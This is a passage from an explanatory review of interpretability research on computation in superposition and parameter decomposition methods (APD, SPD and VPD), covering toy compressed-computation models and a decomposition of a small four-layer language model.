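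Wider networks should gain more from sharing, because the allowed number of circuits grows with the square of D/d, while the number that fit without sharing grows only in proportion to D/d. At D = 10,000, the same threshold would allow 25,000 circuits of width 4, compared with 2,500 without sharing. The larger figure is an extrapolation that does not appear in the post, and it may be optimistic. The full worst-case condition also contains log T, and including it lowers the figure to about 14,000.

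The hand-set network was not the most efficient design for this task either. The aim was to test a method that would work for many kinds of circuits, so the network recomputes every indicator in every layer, even though the indicators never change. Copying them forward would have kept their errors from compounding, and one reader soon found an error-free construction for a single active circuit. Extra layers that only clean up noise could also help, but they need variables with a fixed set of allowed values. The indicators meet this requirement, but the rotated vectors do so only if the circuits are limited to certain angles.

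If independent circuits use so much of a network's capacity, it is puzzling that language models can memorise so many facts. *Rotations in Superposition* offers two guesses. Looking up a fact may take far fewer layers than the test used, so errors would build up less. Many lookups may also not be independent. For example, the location of the Eiffel Tower and the capital of France are both Paris, so a model can use the same neurons for both lookups without telling them apart.

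## 2025 and 2026: trained networks and parameter decomposition

In the packing construction of October 2024, the large network's weights are a sum of one part per circuit. If training produces networks roughly like this, researchers might be able to recover the parts from the trained weights. Apollo published a first attempt in January 2025, when Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They cited the packing post as a theoretical reason to think that parts of the weights can describe more functions than a network has neurons.

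### Three aims for a decomposition

There are endlessly many ways to write a set of weights as a sum. One of them gives every neuron a part of its own, which is accurate but needlessly long, and the parts are as polysemantic as the neurons. Braun and colleagues therefore set three aims. Faithfulness means that the parts add up to the original weights. Minimality means that the network needs as few parts as possible to reproduce its output on any one input. Simplicity means that each part uses as little machinery as possible, so it should span few layers and have a low rank in each. (The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one pieces that add up to it, where each piece reads one direction and writes one direction.)

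Suppose neurons scattered over several layers of a network store the fact that the sky is blue. A good decomposition would have one part for this fact, and removing that part would change the output only on inputs where the network uses the fact.

For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributes to the output. It then runs the network using only the sum of the highest-scoring parts as its weights, and adjusts the parts to bring the output closer to that of the original network. Two further penalties keep the sum of all parts close to the original weights and the rank of the highest-scoring parts low. On three toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers knew, APD recovered those mechanisms with small errors.

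Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) was impractical for networks much larger than toy models, because each part took as much memory as the whole network. It also worked only within a narrow range of settings, and the user had to specify in advance how many parts should be active. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the full-sized parts with rank-one subcomponents, each a piece of a single weight matrix. The new method, SPD, trains small additional networks to predict how far each subcomponent can be removed on a given input, then tests the predictions by removing the unneeded subcomponents by random amounts. Researchers still have to group the subcomponents into circuits afterwards. Bushnaq and Braun did most of this work at Apollo, but all three authors were at Goodfire when the paper appeared in June 2025.

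### The dispute over compressed computation

One of APD's test cases was a new toy model of "compressed computation", in which a network with 50 ReLU neurons has to compute a function of each of 100 features. Each feature x is usually 0 and otherwise lies between −1 and 1, and the network must output x + ReLU(x) for each. A residual connection carries x to the output, so the neurons should only have to compute the ReLUs. A network that computed 50 of these perfectly and ignored the rest would have an average squared error of about 0.083 per active feature. The trained network had a lower error, which looked like computation in superposition.

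*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2025) traced the advantage to the residual connection. The model embeds the features as random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. Because these directions are not quite perpendicular, reading them back mixes a little of every feature into the outputs for the others. The neurons can lower the loss by cancelling some of this mixing. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the model is equivalent to one with no residual connection and the target ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M describes the mixing.

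This let them vary the mixing directly. With M set to zero, the network no longer beat 0.083 on sparse inputs. A network trained with mixing returned to the naive loss when they fine-tuned it on clean targets, which is evidence against the possibility that mixing only helps training find a good solution that would work without it. The advantage grew with the size of M, up to a point, and a random M worked much like the original. They kept the "probably" because they could not fully reverse-engineer the network. Weights they derived from M alone beat the naive solution but did not match the trained one.

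APD and SPD had both separated the 100 functions in this model. The critique makes that success much weaker evidence that either method can separate circuits that a network computes in superposition.

Stefan Heimersheim, a co-author of both the original paper and the critique, then helped find a version of the model that does seem to compute in superposition. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection and trained the network on the fourth power of the error. With squared error, one error of 1 adds as much to the loss as a hundred errors of 0.1. With the fourth power, it adds a hundred times as much, so ignoring half the features is heavily penalized.

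The network learned all 100 features about equally well. The best baseline without superposition, which computes half the features exactly and adds a constant to the outputs of the others, had a loss about 26 times higher. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim agree with the critique that training on ordinary squared error gives the naive solution, even without the residual connection. When they raised the error to a power higher than 2, the network spread the error evenly over the features at every exponent they tried, the lowest being 2.5.

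They also worked out most of the mechanism. Each feature has large positive weights to between five and seven neurons and small negative weights to the rest, and each neuron serves ten to twelve features. The output weights approximately invert this encoding. When the researchers moved one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons, the network's strongest output was always for the second feature. The network also shrinks its outputs to about 81 per cent of the correct value, which limits leakage into the outputs of inactive features. A reconstruction with three adjustable numbers, given the list of which neurons serve which feature, had a loss only 1.13 times that of the trained network.

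This looks a lot like the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues, although the network computes ReLUs of continuous values rather than ANDs. It is the best evidence so far that training can find such a code. But the network has only one layer of neurons, so the noise that returns from the second layer onwards does not arise, and in the main experiment every feature has its own input. A larger version, with 500 neurons and 1,000 features embedded in 500 dimensions, also spread its error evenly, but the researchers did not check whether it used the same code. The dependence on the loss is another limitation, because language models are not trained on squared or fourth-power error.

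Training does not always lead to sparse codes. In *Compressed Computation*, the 2025 study that shares its name with Apollo's model, Newgas trained small networks on universal AND itself and found dense circuits, in which every neuron contributes to every output. The main proof instead gives each neuron a small random subset of the features. The closest theoretical match is the result on random networks, whose readouts also use all the neurons. So there is some experimental support for computing with shared neurons, but the sparse design in the proofs is only one of the solutions that training finds.

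### Decomposing a language model

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied SPD to GPT-2 Small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. They found 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing one or two of these in the first layer made the model much less likely to name the right sport for one sentence, with little effect on the other. Because the experiment used only two sentences, it cannot show how many circuits the whole model contains.

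In May 2026, a team at Goodfire and the MATS research programme, joined by Linsefors, decomposed a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It allows more subcomponents than a matrix has rows or columns, so that it can find mechanisms that work on superposed features. For this, the paper cites the forum post that proposed universal AND, the packing post and the 2022 toy models.

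VPD differs from SPD mainly in how it tests the subcomponents it has marked as unneeded. SPD removes them by random amounts. VPD also uses an optimiser, called the adversary, to search for the combination of removals that damages the output most. Without some test of this kind, a decomposition could reproduce the network's behaviour without describing its mechanisms. For example, it could contain a separate part for every training example, each giving the right output when used alone. Such parts would fail the test because leaving them partly switched on for other examples would wreck the output.

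The number of subcomponents selected can depend heavily on the test. For the prompt "The prince lost his crown", six subcomponents were enough to predict "his" when all the others were turned off. When the selection also had to withstand an adversary, 160 remained.

The researchers allowed 38,912 subcomponents across the model's 24 weight matrices. At the end of training, 9,972 were in use, and each token position needed an average of 205. Many respond to recognisable things, such as the word "it", opening brackets or the first character of an emoticon. One pair directs attention to the last few tokens, and its weights are spread over several attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. This fits the packing post's suggestion that circuits need not follow a network's architecture, but it isn't evidence of superposition by itself, because a layer can spread a computation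 over several heads and still perform fewer computations than it has heads.

The decomposition is only partly faithful. With just the needed subcomponents switched on, the model's prediction loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. Adversarial search damages the predictions far more. The KL divergence between the original and altered predictions, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. Removing all the decomposed weights gives a divergence of about 67.

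The theory would predict some of this failure. In the models of Hänni and colleagues and in both *Circuits in Superposition* posts, inactive circuits add small errors with random signs, which mostly cancel. If 10,000 inactive circuits each contribute an error of size e, the total is typically about 100e. An adversary that removes only the circuits with negative errors can raise it to about 5,000e. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore argue that full robustness is too strict a requirement, and they apply the adversary's removals to a whole batch of text so that it can't tailor them to one input. That should make it rely more on real defects in the decomposition. But it still tunes about 39,000 removal amounts on a batch of about 65,000 tokens, so it could also be exploiting noise. The researchers suspect that a considerably more robust decomposition is possible.

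It is also unclear whether the method finds a unique set of parts. When the researchers reran the decomposition from different random starting points, the closest matches between runs had an average cosine similarity of only 0.28. Identical subcomponents would score 1, and untrained ones scored 0.01.

### Counting the pieces

Each of the four layers has four attention matrices and two matrices that lead into and out of its 3,072 neurons. Every matrix has a side of length 768, so its rank is at most 768, and the 24 matrices have a combined maximum rank of 18,432. The 9,972 rank-one subcomponents in use are well below that limit, so their total number does not require superposition.

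In layer 1, no matrix uses more subcomponents than its rank. The four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) use 15, 48, 226 and 97 of the layer's 848 subcomponents, and the two neuron matrices use the other 462.

Layer 0 uses 3,709, so at least one of its matrices probably uses more than its rank of 768. If none did, the value, output and neuron matrices could account for at most 3,072, and the query and key matrices would have to account for at least 637. In layer 1, the query and key matrices used 63 between them. Layer 1 may be a poor guide, though, because the researchers suspect that its decomposition went somewhat wrong.

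If a matrix had more subcomponents than its rank, that would show it reads or writes overlapping directions, which is superposition of features. The evidence is even weaker for computation in superposition, which requires more computations than neurons. The model has 12,288 neurons, more than the number of subcomponents in all its matrices combined. The limit on subcomponents does not explain the low count, because the number in use stayed about the same when the researchers raised the limit fourfold. The result agrees with Bushnaq's remark in December 2025 that GPT-2 Small rarely shows more rank-one pieces than neurons in a layer.

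These counts would be strong evidence against the theory if each subcomponent were one circuit, but several circuits can merge into one subcomponent. Gibson's ping-pong construction, a hand-designed network from 2025, fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers of width 21 and computes without error as long as only one is active. The circuits come in groups of eight that share exactly the same input neurons or the same output neurons. If eight circuits read different directions v₁, …, v₈ but all write the same direction u, their weights add up to

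uv₁ᵀ + … + uv₈ᵀ = u(v₁ + … + v₈)ᵀ,

which is again a rank-one matrix. A decomposition could therefore report eight subcomponents where there are 64 circuits. Eight is fewer than the 21 neurons, so the network would seem to have no computation in superposition, even though it has three times as many circuits as neurons.

Minimality does not prevent this merger, because only one circuit is active at a time and the network needs one subcomponent per input whether or not the group is split. VPD adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than linearly with how often a subcomponent is needed. A merged subcomponent needed 8,000 times therefore incurs a larger penalty than eight subcomponents needed 1,000 times each do in total, which favours splitting it.

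The researchers introduced this penalty after noticing subcomponents that seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when their input was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. The penalty may not have removed all such cases, since the published decomposition still includes a subcomponent automatically labeled as separating function words (positive) from content words (negative).

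Errors in the other direction are possible too. A circuit that spans several matrices, or handles more than one dimension, needs several subcomponents. For example, the decomposition's group for left angle brackets has subcomponents in both layer 1 and layer 2. Very rare circuits may be missing from the count, because a subcomponent counts as in use only if its average importance is above one in a million. A fact that the model uses once in ten million tokens would fall below that threshold, and stored facts are among the most plausible candidates for circuits that a network packs together in large numbers.
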